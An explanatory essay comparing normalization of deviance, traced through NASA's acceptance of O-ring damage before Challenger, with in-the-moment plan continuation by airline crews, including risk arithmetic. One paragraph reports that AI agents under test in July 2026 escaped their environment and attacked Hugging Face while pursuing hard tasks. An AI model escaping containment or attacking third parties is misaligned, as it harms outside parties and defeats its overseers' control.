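# Normalization of Deviance Compared with In-the-Moment Plan Continuation

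## The two failures and the terms used to describe them

Normalization of deviance and plan continuation are two ways competent people carry on when they should stop. In normalization of deviance, a group sees the same warning sign many times over months or years without harm and gradually comes to treat it as acceptable. In plan continuation, one person or a small crew sticks to the original plan during a single operation after conditions have changed enough to call for a different one. The first idea comes from a sociologist's study of the space shuttle Challenger, and the second from research on airline pilots. The two look very similar after an accident because in both cases someone had a warning and went ahead.

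On 8 February 1985 Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's solid rocket boosters, briefed the booster project office at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Two weeks earlier a shuttle had launched with its booster seals at 53°F, the coldest launch so far. In one joint of each booster, hot gas had got past the first of the two rubber O-rings that seal the gap between segments. For the first time, heat had also reached a second, backup ring. Thiokol told the office that the next flight could show the same behaviour and concluded that "the condition is not desirable but is acceptable," as the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later reported. NASA's top-level readiness review thirteen days later included one reference to the damage and no detailed analysis. The next shuttle flew in April and returned safely, as did the eight after it. On 28 January 1986 an O-ring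 seal failed on Challenger, which broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, killing its crew of seven.

American Airlines Flight 1420 left Dallas/Fort Worth at about 10:40 p.m. on 1 June 1999 with 145 people aboard, according to *Runway Overrun During Landing, American Airlines Flight 1420*, a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents in the United States. Near Little Rock, Arkansas, the pilots saw lightning and found a thunderstorm northwest of the airport on their radar. Benjamin Berman and Key Dismukes, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center, pointed out in a 2006 article for the Flight Safety Foundation that the pilots could not yet know whether they would land before the storm arrived. Air traffic control then passed on repeated reports of shifting winds, gusts, heavy rain and low visibility. The crew accepted a different runway, tried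 a visual approach to save time, changed to an instrument approach and kept going. They touched down at 11:50 p.m. without having armed the spoilers, panels on the wings that help an aircraft to brake. Twenty-four seconds later the aircraft crashed beyond the end of the runway, killing eleven people, including the captain.

The people at the Marshall briefing had a finished flight to study and two months before the next one. They were in effect deciding how much damage would count as acceptable from then on. The pilots had minutes and were deciding only what to do next.

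### Where the terms come from

Diane Vaughan, then a sociologist at Boston College, spent about nine years studying the Challenger records. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (first published in 1996), Vaughan (2015) traced how NASA's insiders repeatedly saw evidence that something was wrong and came to find it acceptable. When the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, after a piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch, she joined the investigation board's staff and saw the same process again. Vaughan writes in *System Effects*, a chapter comparing the two losses, that in both cases the experts explained the danger away by repeatedly accepting anomalies that "deviated from expected performance." The "deviance" in "normalization of deviance" is therefore a departure from what engineers expected of the machine and need not involve misconduct.

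The process runs roughly as follows. Someone accepts an anomaly for the first time, and the operation ends without obvious failure. That decision becomes a precedent, and people judge the next anomaly against it instead of the original expectation. Each good outcome commits them further in front of their colleagues, which makes it harder to reverse course. Newcomers who find the practice odd hear the reasoning behind it and go along.

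The evidence that arrives in the meantime does little to interrupt this process. Vaughan describes three patterns in that evidence. Signals were mixed when a flight with damage was followed by one with little or none, which convinced engineers that they had fixed the problem. They were weak when an incident seemed so unusual that nobody expected it to happen again. They became routine when damage occurred so often that it seemed part of the machine's normal operation.

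Vaughan thinks such decisions lasted partly because of conditions at NASA that not every organization shares. NASA was also under production pressure, which is when demands of schedule, cost or competition make it harder to stop. It also had what she calls structural secrecy, meaning that the division of labour and reporting lines kept the people responsible for oversight from seeing how serious the problem was, even though no one hid it. Senior reviewers knew about the O-rings and the foam, but they relied on the project groups to interpret what they knew, and those groups had already judged the damage safe.

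Plan continuation has a narrower origin. Judith Orasanu and Lynne Martin, also at NASA Ames, started from an NTSB review of 37 airline accidents in which crew behaviour was a cause. The NTSB had found that tactical decision errors contributed to 25 of them. *Errors in Aviation Decision Making* (Orasanu and Martin, 1998) describes a common pattern among these 25, in which crews decided to continue with their original plan when conditions suggested that another course might be more prudent, usually while the evidence was ambiguous or still changing. A typical case is a crew that continues a landing when it might have done better to go around (climb away and try again). Berman and Dismukes later used the term "plan continuation bias" for a deep-rooted tendency to behave like this, whereas "plan continuation" refers only to the behaviour.

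### Words for comparing them

An *anomaly* is an observation that departs from what the design, rules or instructions led people to expect. Examples are soot behind a seal that should have held and a crosswind above the airline's limit. An *episode* is one bounded operation, such as a launch or a flight.

The *standard* is the level of anomaly that a group treats as acceptable at a given time, whether written down or not. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, described a partly unwritten standard to the Presidential Commission. He testified that before each flight his people asked whether the latest damage lay "within our experience base" and whether the earlier analysis and tests still held. Such a standard can shift without anyone deciding to change it, because every flight that survives worse damage than before expands the experience base.

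A *near miss* is an episode in which an anomaly could have caused harm but did not. The shuttle had a clear one in April 1985, when the primary ring in one booster's nozzle joint never sealed and the backup ring eroded but held. Engineers discovered this in June, when they took the joint apart. Near misses are ambiguous evidence, because people can take them as proof of danger or as proof that the backup works. Orasanu and Martin use windshear, a sudden change in wind along an aircraft's path, to illustrate the general problem. One aircraft may land safely in windshear and the next may not, so a safe landing is poor evidence of a good decision.

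*Carry-over* is anything that passes from one episode to the next and can change later decisions, such as a flight record, a precedent or a habit. Normalization of deviance depends on it, but plan continuation can occur without it, even on a crew's first flight together. Pilots do bring experience from earlier flights, however. Berman and Dismukes think that pilots who deviate from procedures and land safely come to accept greater risks without noticing, which is one reason a single accident can contain both failures.

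| | Normalization of deviance | Plan continuation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides | A group, through reviews and approvals, often with members joining and leaving | One operator or a small crew |
| Over what time | Many episodes, over months or years; for the O-rings, from November 1981 to January 1986 | Part of one episode, often minutes; Flight 1420 lasted about 70 minutes in all |
| What changes | The standard | Only the conduct, measured against a standard that stays where it was |
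| What feedback arrives | The result of each finished episode, usually a good one, with time to inspect the damage | Fragments of information while the work goes on; the result comes too late to correct the decision |
| What the people involved believe | They understand the anomaly, and it is an acceptable risk | The plan will still work out |

The row on what changes matters most for telling the two apart. American Airlines' crosswind limit for landing did not change after Flight 1420 set off. AIN (2008), an aviation news outlet, reported that the NTSB listed the crew's continuing beyond that limit among the contributing factors. The NTSB gave as a probable cause the crew's failure to break off the approach once severe thunderstorms had moved into the airport area. An investigator could compare the landing with the airline's own limit, but anyone who had compared the shuttle's seals with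 NASA's working standard in 1985 would have found them acceptable, because NASA had loosened the standard as the damage worsened.

### Two common misreadings

Normalization of deviance can occur while people follow the rules, although many take the term to mean breaking rules and getting used to it. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, for instance, explains deviance as ignoring safety protocols or otherwise relaxing standards. Vaughan began close to that view. She was looking for a case of organizational misconduct, and she recalls in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that, from the Commission's report, "it looked like you had amoral, calculating managers." About halfway through a year of reading the hearing transcripts, she concluded that she had made a tremendous mistake. She told Davies (1996), in *Risk in the rules*, that what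 she had taken for violations were "actions completely consistent with NASA rules." Following the rules even added to the trouble, because people who had done so felt sure they had done everything possible for safety.

The Presidential Commission found at least one lapse in procedure at NASA, although Astronomy magazine reports that NASA's people followed every prescribed procedure. In July 1985 Marshall placed a formal launch constraint on the shuttle because of O-ring damage, and Mulloy then waived it for each flight. NASA's rules required such constraints to be reported to the next level of management, which apparently never learned of this one. The lapse does not refute Vaughan's thesis, which concerns what people believed they were doing. Thiokol openly presented its "not desirable but is acceptable" judgment to its customer, which people who thought they were cheating would not have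 done.

The difference affects which remedy is appropriate. If rule-breaking had been the problem, removing the rule-breakers should have done much to fix it. After Challenger, the managers responsible for the flawed decisions were transferred or retired early, and NASA tightened its procedures. Vaughan argues that the pattern returned with Columbia because its organizational causes remained.

The usual mistake with plan continuation is to offer the term as the reason for an accident. Saying that a crew pressed on because of plan continuation only repeats that it pressed on. Berman and Dismukes make this criticism of the word "complacency" and the phrase "intentional deviation", which they call "labels, not explanations". The same criticism applies to their own term "bias" until someone explains where the bias comes from, and they go on to propose an explanation. Orasanu and Martin, more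 cautiously, offer four contributing factors as hypotheses.

The same conduct can also have different causes. *Identifying Error Inducing Contexts in Aviation* (Martin, Davison and colleagues, 1999) distinguishes misjudging the situation from misjudging the best course of action. A pilot who does not realize that a storm has reached the runway may fly the same approach as one who knows and expects to cope. A better weather display would help only the first pilot.

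The term also does not establish that continuing was a bad risk. Orasanu and Martin worked from accident reports and concede that they could not know how often pilots continued in very similar circumstances and landed without trouble. Berman and Dismukes found the bias in at least nine of the 19 accidents they studied. That figure shows how common continuing is among accidents, but not how often it leads to one.

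### AI agents, runs and deployments

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by taking actions through software tools over many steps. It may browse the web, read email or write code, with "limited human intervention" (The Indian Express, *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*). A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from its instructions to its stop. A deployment is the use of an agent, inside or outside the company that made it, usually for many runs. A run is comparable to a flight and a deployment to a launch programme, except that what carries over between runs may include the agent's stored memory or further training as well as the habits of the people in charge. When something goes wrong, the agent may have kept to a failing plan within a run, or people may have grown used to its anomalies over many runs. Johann Rehberger,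 whom Willison quotes, described the human failure in 2025, when he saw companies skipping human oversight because "it worked last time". In July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts machine-learning tools. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI writes that it first understood the attack mainly as a security issue, and later as the work of models that resorted to misaligned strategies, ones at odds with their developers' intentions, to solve hard tasks. That account places the failure within the runs. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object that investigators who concentrate on model behaviour and neglect the design environment and management's decisions risk building the company's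 defence for it.

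## How repeated survival changed NASA's standard for O-ring damage

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that when Thiokol designed the booster joint, nobody there or at NASA expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. The designers relied on putty to keep heat away from the primary ring and its backup, so the acceptable amount of heat damage was zero. But by late 1985, a booster could come back with soot behind a primary ring, and this might go unmentioned at the next top-level readiness review.

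Vaughan breaks the change into a cycle of five steps:

1. A signal of potential danger appears.
2. Officials formally acknowledge the danger.
3. Engineers review the evidence.
4. Officials formally accept the risk.
5. The shuttle flies, and its return supplies evidence for the next review.

Each review started from the previous review's conclusion, so NASA kept revising what it considered acceptable performance without noticing how much its standard had changed overall.

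### From the first tests to the first erosion, 1977–1983

In 1977 Thiokol filled a motor case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. Its engineers had calculated that pressure would push the two metal parts of each joint together. The parts bent away from each other instead, opening a gap that one Thiokol supervisor later put at up to 0.052 inches. Engineers called this joint rotation. As the gap widened, the secondary ring could lose contact with the metal, leaving the joint without a backup seal.

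Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, thought that joint rotation would cause significant problems, though Thiokol's engineers did not. In October 1977 he called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable", and in January 1979 he drafted a memo objecting that the joint made the seal work in a way that violated industry and government practice. The Commission found no reply to the memo. The next month Ray took the data to two seal manufacturers, and officials at one said NASA seemed to be asking the ring to perform beyond its intended design. Ray was judging the joint by standards older than the shuttle. Such comparisons became rarer once the shuttle was flying.

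NASA officially accepted the joint in 1980. A committee reviewing the whole shuttle asked for full-scale tests of the joint, but NASA's programme staff replied that the tests already done or scheduled were enough, given larger rings and thicker shims (metal spacers that tighten the joint). In November NASA listed the joint as "Criticality 1R", meaning that its total failure could destroy the shuttle but it had a backup. The engineers who wrote the entry added that nobody could verify that the backup would work once the motor passed about 40% of its maximum pressure. The shuttle first flew five months later.

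On the second flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded a primary ring to a depth of 0.053 inches in one of the field joints, which workers assemble at the launch site. The cycle skipped its second step this time. Nobody raised the erosion at the top-level review before the third flight, and Marshall's staff did not enter it in their problem-tracking system. NASA counted the flight as a success before anyone had formally treated the erosion as a problem.

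After further tests in 1982, Marshall's managers accepted that Ray had been right about the backup. That December they removed the R from the joint's classification, which now listed it as a single point of failure. NASA required redundancy in such a system, so the programme needed a waiver, and Michael Weeks at NASA headquarters signed one on 28 March 1983, a week before the sixth flight. Two NASA managers told the Commission's interviewers that the waiver was approved so that the flight could go ahead, which Weeks denied. He recalled that people in the programme regarded the booster as "one of the least worrisome things we had". Even under the stricter classification, several managers kept applying their old standard, because they still believed that the backup would work except when a joint's dimensions fell at the worst end of their tolerances.

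### Erosion becomes an expected result, 1984–1985

After a flight in February 1984, inspectors found erosion in two joints, and this time Thiokol filed a problem report. Its engineers believed that small holes in the putty focused hot gas into a jet that eroded the ring. They calculated that such a jet could remove at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test showed that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal, a margin of about 5.5%. Keith Coates, at Marshall, complained that Thiokol had not justified its confidence in a ring that had already lost 0.065 inches. On 30 March NASA's top-level review nevertheless approved the next flight, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion". Reviewers had stopped asking why gas was reaching the ring and now asked how much rubber it could remove.

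George Morefield, chief engineer at United Space Boosters, another booster contractor, thought the shuttle's joint was more likely to fail than the Titan rocket's, on which Thiokol had based its design. More than a thousand of the Titan joints had flown without a failure. NASA's deputy administrator asked for a formal review of the seals. Thiokol was supposed to finish the work by 30 May 1984 but did not deliver its final response until August 1985.

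Meanwhile NASA was making the damage more frequent. Before each launch, technicians pumped air between the two rings to check that they sealed, and the air could blow holes in the putty. At the original test pressure, 12% of flights had anomalies in the nozzle joint. The share rose to 56% after NASA doubled the pressure and to 88% after a second doubling. Witnesses from both organizations told the Commission they had known that higher test pressure was linked to more damage. They accepted the higher pressure because at low pressure the putty could hide a ring that was not sealing at all. The higher pressure probably did cause the additional damage, and having this explanation may have made the damage easier for engineers to accept.

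On the 53°F flight of January 1985, gas blew past a field-joint ring before it sealed. The 1984 analysis had not covered this; the main worry until then had been a jet of gas striking a ring that had already sealed. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who inspected the hardware, described a race between the ring sealing and burning away. Thiokol's 18-page analysis of the flight identified low temperature as a factor for the first time but still classed the damage as consistent with earlier erosion data. By the top-level review, Marshall's staff had cut the 18 pages to a single chart, which listed the risk as acceptable and cited the March 1984 review. This is the clearest case of the pattern Vaughan describes, because the earlier acceptance was itself the argument for accepting a new kind of damage.

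In June Thiokol reported bench tests of how well a squeezed ring springs back when the metal moves away from it. At 100°F the ring kept contact throughout. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it still had not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes.

Later that month engineers opened the nozzle joint from the April near miss. The primary ring had lost 0.171 inches, almost twice the supposed maximum of 0.090 and well over twice a newer prediction of 0.070. The backup ring had lost 0.032 inches. Mulloy argued that the prediction applied only to rings that had sealed, and that this one never had. He blamed a leak check done at too low a pressure and proposed raising it. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, later asked him whether the failed nozzle-joint analysis should have cast doubt on the field-joint analysis. He replied that technicians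 were already checking the field joints at the higher pressure. Mulloy's launch constraint covered only the nozzle joint. At the top-level review on 2 July, nobody mentioned that the damage had exceeded the prediction.

Boisjoly drew the opposite conclusion, and on 31 July he wrote to Thiokol's vice president of engineering that flying without fear of failure had been a "mistakenly accepted position" and that the same sequence in a field joint could kill a crew. On 19 August Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA headquarters on the whole history of erosion. They described the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint as "most critical" but advised that it was safe to keep flying. The Commission later judged that this briefing was detailed enough to require a fix before the next flight.

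Robert Hotz, another commissioner, said to Mulloy that NASA had at first taken erosion as a bad sign, then set a limit for it, and that as experience grew, the criteria for flight "went up too". Mulloy agreed that this was so in the case where the primary ring had not sealed.

In December 1985 Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for more than six months. Thiokol's Brian Russell gave 17 reasons for closing the O-ring problem, although a task force was still looking for a solution. When the Commission's chairman asked why he had proposed closing it, Russell answered, "Because I was asked to do it." On 23 January 1986 Marshall's staff recorded the problem as closed. Mulloy said that this was an error and that he had rejected the proposal, but because of the entry, Marshall's quality staff did not raise the constraint during the reviews for Challenger.

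### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

Challenger was due to launch the next morning, and forecasters expected temperatures as low as 18°F overnight. At Thiokol's plant in Utah, Robert Ebeling, who managed the motor's ignition system, called his colleagues together, and they agreed that the cold would put the O-rings far below the temperatures they had data for. On a first call with NASA at 5:45 p.m. Eastern time, Marshall manager Judson Lovingood heard a recommendation to delay and thought that Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme from Houston, should know. Lovingood's superior, Stanley Reinartz, heard only questions and decided not to tell Aldrich.

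The main call began at 8:45 p.m. and linked Utah with Marshall and the Kennedy Space Center. Thirty-four people took part, according to *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance. Boisjoly argued that cold would harden the rubber, so that sealing the gap would be like pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. In *Telecon Meeting*, he recalls being driven that day by the memory of inspecting the boosters from the 53°F flight. When someone pointed out that a flight at 75°F had also come back with soot behind a ring, Boisjoly answered that the colder flight had much more. NASA staff asked him to quantify his concern, and he could not. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, then recommended against launching below 53°F.

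Thiokol's limit came from flight experience rather than the design. It was the temperature of the coldest flight that had returned, which had also produced the worst soot yet seen in a field joint. The engineers who opposed the launch were using the same moving standard as the managers who supported it. They were also using some of the charts Thiokol had earlier used to support flying, an inconsistency that Aerossurance points out invited NASA's challenge. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was "appalled" but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected to a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights under the existing ones, and said NASA might have to wait until April under Thiokol's limit.

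Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson tried again with a sketch and photographs, and stopped when they saw nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the senior manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided to recommend launch. At about 11 p.m. one of them, Joseph Kilminster, read out their reasons. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. The participants at Kennedy and Marshall had not heard the argument in Utah, because the lines were on mute.

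During the break, Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at Kennedy, raised a limit that did not depend on past flights. He understood that Thiokol had qualified the motor only between 40°F and 90°F. Mulloy replied that the 40°F limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald called this reading "asinine" because so much propellant would hardly cool even after several hours at 100 below zero. He told the Commission that he could understand why NASA disputed the 53°F limit, but never how it could accept a recommendation to launch below 40°F.

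Lund later said he changed his mind because the burden of proof had changed. Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly. That night, he testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Nobody could prove that the seal would fail, since most cold-weather evidence was thin and rings had survived before. Under the usual burden of proof, the same thin evidence would have stopped the launch.

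At about 11:30 p.m. Mulloy called Aldrich to say that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters. He did not mention the O-rings, which he considered an issue resolved at his level of management. William Lucas, Marshall's director, had heard from Reinartz and Mulloy at about 7 p.m. that Thiokol was worried about the seals in the cold. At 5 a.m. they told him that the two organizations had discussed the matter and agreed to launch. Lucas testified that he would have objected if he had known how many engineers opposed the launch. By the Commission's figures, the joint was at 31°F when Challenger lifted off, 22 degrees colder than on any previous launch.

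### What kept the cycle going

Production pressure worked mostly by raising the evidence needed to stop flights. NASA did halt them for problems that plainly threatened the vehicle, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine. But Vaughan argues that NASA would not delay the schedule for a thorough study of an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Such pressure needs no order from above, and Aerossurance notes that nobody has proved the popular story that the White House or NASA headquarters pressed for the Challenger launch.

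The same pressure slowed the repair. In October 1985 Ebeling began a report on the seal task force with the word "HELP!" He complained that only eight to ten engineers were committed to the task force, while the people they needed in manufacturing and quality control had other work. Thompson had proposed thicker shims and wider rings as quick ways to reduce the risk. He testified that one objection to the wider ring was that staff might confuse it with the nearly identical existing size.

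Structural secrecy is harder to assess, because the sources disagree about how much people knew. Vaughan writes that everyone at NASA knew about the O-ring problem and its history. But John Young, who headed the astronaut office, called the joint "the secret seal", and NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, said that he would have demanded a redesign in 1982 had he known that it lacked a backup. Most likely, many people heard about the erosion without learning what it meant. Managers above Marshall had heard that rings were burning but not about the launch constraint, and the one-page chart of February 1985 had given them no information about cold.

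Independent checks did little to correct this. NASA's internal safety organization lost staff as the agency handed oversight to contractors, and it could not run its own tests. An outside safety panel was more independent but visited rarely and learned of a problem only if engineers had already classed it as serious.

Finally, the shuttle came back from every mission with anomalies on many parts, so one more burnt ring did not stand out. NASA's tracking practice made repeated damage even easier to overlook. The Commission found that reviewers carried forward only anomalies outside previous flight experience. An anomaly that recurred could therefore drop out of the reports.

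### The cycle as a rule

The core of this process fits in one line. Let *S* be the standard before a flight and *d* the damage that inspectors find afterwards. If the shuttle returns safely, then

new *S* = the larger of *S* and *d*.

Suppose a group starts with a standard of 3, in arbitrary units, and survives four flights with damage of 2, 5, 4 and 8. The table compares its moving standard with one that stays at 3.

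| Flight | Damage | Moving standard before the flight | Judged by the moving standard | Moving standard afterwards | Judged by a fixed standard of 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Acceptable | 3 | Acceptable |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 too high | 5 | 2 too high |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | Acceptable | 5 | 1 too high |
| 4 | 8 | 5 | 3 too high | 8 | 5 too high |

The third flight shows the difference best, because damage that would have alarmed the group at the start now looks like an improvement. The level of damage the group accepts never falls, even after a flight with little damage. A flight that survives by luck raises that level as much as a safe flight with the same damage. After the fourth flight, the group would accept damage of 8 without discussion.

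NASA's history fits this rule only loosely. The 0.053 inches of erosion on the second flight remained the deepest found on a primary ring in a field joint, so by that measure the damage never grew. But damage became more frequent and took new forms. Soot got past the primary ring, then heat reached the backup, and then a nozzle ring never sealed. Reviewers also considered calculations and laboratory tests as well as what had survived. They explained the loss of 0.171 inches as a special case and didn't adopt it as a new limit. The rule describes the direction of their decisions but leaves out the engineering arguments that made each one seem reasonable.

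Loosening a standard is sometimes justified, because engineers learn from flights that some early limits were too strict. It becomes a problem when the argument rests mostly on the fact that earlier flights survived, since survival is weak evidence about the risk of a rare failure.

### What 24 safe flights could show

Challenger's last mission was the shuttle's 25th. Suppose, for simplicity, that each of the 24 earlier flights had the same chance *p* of ending in disaster and that the flights were independent. The probability of 24 safe returns is then (1 − *p*)²⁴. Setting this equal to 5% and solving gives

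*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 11.7%.

This is a 95% upper bound. If the true risk had been any higher, 24 straight successes would have had less than a 1-in-20 chance of occurring. NASA's record was therefore compatible with losing a shuttle on roughly one flight in nine. Laplace's rule of succession, which treats every value of *p* as equally likely before the first flight, gives a single estimate. After 24 successes, it puts the risk of losing the next flight at (0 + 1)/(24 + 2), or 1 in 26.

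In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the Commission, reported that estimates within the programme of the risk of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 per flight among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. He remarked that at the managers' figure, NASA could launch every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one shuttle. The 24 safe flights did little to show which estimate was right, because the chance of such a record was 79% at a risk of 1 in 100 and over 99.9% at 1 in 100,000. NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss to bring the 95% upper bound on the risk down to the managers' figure.

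NASA's culture did not encourage this sort of calculation. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes Will Willoughby, the agency's former head of reliability, as saying "Statistics don't count for anything".

The arithmetic also assumes that the next flight resembles the earlier ones, which was not true of Challenger. During the teleconference, the managers looked only at the temperatures of damaged flights, which showed no pattern. The Commission added the undamaged flights and found that three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above had heat damage in a field joint, compared with all four at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. That figure overstates the evidence a little because the Commission chose its dividing line after seeing the data.

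Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989) later used data from 23 of the earlier launches to estimate the risk of a catastrophic failure in a field joint. They put it at 13% or more at 31°F and about 2% at 60°F. The estimate for 31°F is uncertain because it extends the trend 22 degrees below the coldest earlier flight, and they made it knowing the outcome. Still, Thiokol's bench tests had already provided a physical reason to expect trouble in the cold, and everything in the calculation was available before the launch. By this estimate, waiting for a warmer day would have removed most of the risk of joint failure.

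### Whether the managers knew they were gambling

The Commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol accepted growing risk apparently because they "got away with it last time", and Feynman compared their decisions to "a kind of Russian roulette". According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Commission argued that managers "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous. That phrase covers two very different charges, that managers knowingly gambled with seven lives or that they failed to see the danger because they reasoned badly.

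Vaughan rejects the first charge, writing that "No one was playing 'Russian roulette'" (quoted by Aerossurance). In her view, the engineering analysis and the safe return of later missions convinced both engineers and managers that flying was safe. She had reviewed 122,000 pages of NASA documents and 160 interviews from the investigation, and conducted interviews of her own. She found that some of the apparent recklessness came from a misunderstood term. Commissioners heard that Mulloy had "waived" a constraint and thought he had ignored it, but a waiver was a formal procedure at NASA.

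The Commission found that neither Thiokol's management nor Marshall's project managers seemed to believe that the erosion was critical, which is evidence against the gambling account. It relied partly on letters from the time, which deserve more weight than testimony because after the accident every manager had a motive to say that he had thought the joint safe. Feynman similarly described people who took each safe flight as a sign that the risk had fallen, whereas a person playing Russian roulette knows that the odds are the same at each pull of the trigger. There is still real evidence for the gambling account. Managers had classified the joint as a single point of failure that could kill the crew, Thiokol had written "accept risk" beside the damage from the 53°F flight, and Boisjoly had warned his superiors in writing about the loss of human life.

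So Vaughan has the better account of what the managers believed, but that doesn't mean they had good grounds for believing it. Mulloy told the Commission that the joint had a safety factor of two and a half, because a ring could lose 0.125 inches and still seal, while the worst erosion in a field joint had been 0.053 inches. A member of the Commission's staff pointed out that NASA's reviewers had earlier relied on a margin of about 5%, with erosion of 0.090 inches against a limit of 0.095. Fifteen months after the reviewers accepted that margin, engineers found a ring that had lost 0.171 inches. This gave anyone who trusted the calculation a strong reason to stop, which supports the charge that the managers should have known.

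### Evidence from outside NASA

A single shuttle programme cannot show how common normalization of deviance is. Sedlar and colleagues (2023) systematically reviewed research on it in high-risk industries and found 33 papers that met their criteria. They identified four themes in these papers: production pressure, organizational culture, growing used to risk, and the absence of bad consequences. The match with Vaughan's account is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the papers already used her concept, so their authors were likely to look for the conditions she had named. The review also does not estimate how often groups that survive an anomaly go on to loosen their standards, and the reviewers call their framework preliminary.

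Experiments can test more directly whether surviving a risk makes people feel safer, which is one step in the cycle. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that people count a near miss as a success and so feel safer, regardless of the calculated risk. In their second experiment (detailed in the article's electronic companion), two groups saw the same failure data, but only one also read a paragraph about near misses. That group made riskier choices. Because the failure data were the same, the likely cause was learning that others had come through safely. The participants made decisions individually in a simulation, without colleagues, contracts or years of precedent, so the result supports this one step but cannot confirm the whole cycle.

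Later work shows that the effect depends on how people interpret the event. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, defined near misses as good outcomes that depended on chance and studied them in settings such as an approaching hurricane and an oil rig in the path of a storm. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen underestimated the danger and took more risk, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. In July 1985, Boisjoly believed the crew had nearly died because the nozzle ring had never sealed. At its readiness review, NASA treated the problem as a leak check that needed more pressure, and the shuttle flew again that month.

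## How an operator presses on within a single operation

NASA accepted O-ring damage in formal reviews, but a pilot who presses on with an approach may never consciously decide to continue. *Human Error or System Error* (Dismukes, 2009) describes plan continuation bias as working below awareness, so the pilot never steps back to reassess the situation.

### Where the decision can go wrong

In Orasanu and Martin's account, a pilot first assesses the situation, including how dangerous it is and how much time is left, and then chooses a course of action. Because conditions change during a flight, the pilot has to keep reassessing both. Experts seldom compare every option. They recognise a kind of problem, recall a solution and use it if it seems good enough, which is reasonable when time is short. On an approach, however, the crew already has a plan that seems good enough, and will tend to keep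 it until something shows that it isn't.

A situation is hardest to read when it worsens gradually, because no single report is bad enough to stand out. Orasanu and Martin write that crews are typically in a "go" frame of mind and need a lot of evidence before they change a plan already under way. In their Flight Safety Foundation article, Berman and Dismukes point out that pilots have to piece this evidence together from wind reports, radar images and the view through the windscreen while flying, and that each piece fades quickly from memory. People who expect one situation are also less likely to notice signs of another.

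A crew can read the weather correctly and still underestimate the risk. Pilots who have landed safely in similar conditions expect to do so again, and they are usually right. The psychologist James Reason called this "frequency gambling". Orasanu and Martin give the example of landing at Alaskan airports where conditions are often bad. A pilot who has had only good outcomes also has no baseline for telling when a flight is starting to go worse than usual.

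The crew then has to choose what to do. Sometimes a rule prescribes the response, but other decisions involve real trade-offs, such as which alternative airport to use, and it is harder to say that a crew chose wrongly. In either case, a captain who diverts has to justify the delay and the fuel, which is harder when the evidence is ambiguous.

Laboratory research on framing suggests another reason to press on. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people tend to avoid risk when choosing between gains and to accept it when choosing between losses. For a crew that expected to land, going around means a certain small loss, while continuing means a small chance of a terrible one. Berman and Dismukes think this pushes pilots towards continuing. Orasanu and Martin leave open whether pilots see a diversion as a loss.

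Rechecking the decision to continue should catch earlier mistakes, but continuing in bad conditions makes rechecking harder. Berman and Dismukes call this snowballing workload. A difficult approach takes up the crew's attention, so they respond to each event as it comes and stop asking, "Is this going to work out?" They carry on by default, which creates more work.

The crew of Southwest Airlines Flight 1455 continued an approach that was far outside the airline's limits. In March 2000 air traffic control brought their Boeing 737 in high and fast towards Burbank, California. The airline's procedures called for a stable approach by 1,000 feet above the runway, but at that height the aircraft was more than 50 knots too fast and descending at over three times the desired rate. Automated warnings of "sink rate" and "pull up" sounded repeatedly. The first officer saw that the approach was outside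 its limits but said nothing, because he could see the captain doing all he could to correct it. They landed at 182 knots, more than 40 above the target speed, and the aircraft went through a blast fence and across a street before stopping near a service station. Two passengers were seriously hurt. The captain said afterwards that he had no idea the aircraft was going so fast, although airspeed is among the most basic readings in a cockpit.

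### Stopping one step late

A small calculation shows how someone can keep updating in the right direction and still stop too late. Suppose that an accident would be 50 times as bad as breaking off the operation. Continuing is then worthwhile only while the chance of an accident is below 1 in 50, or 2%. (For an airliner the accident would be far more than 50 times as bad, so the threshold would be far lower. The round numbers are only for illustration.)

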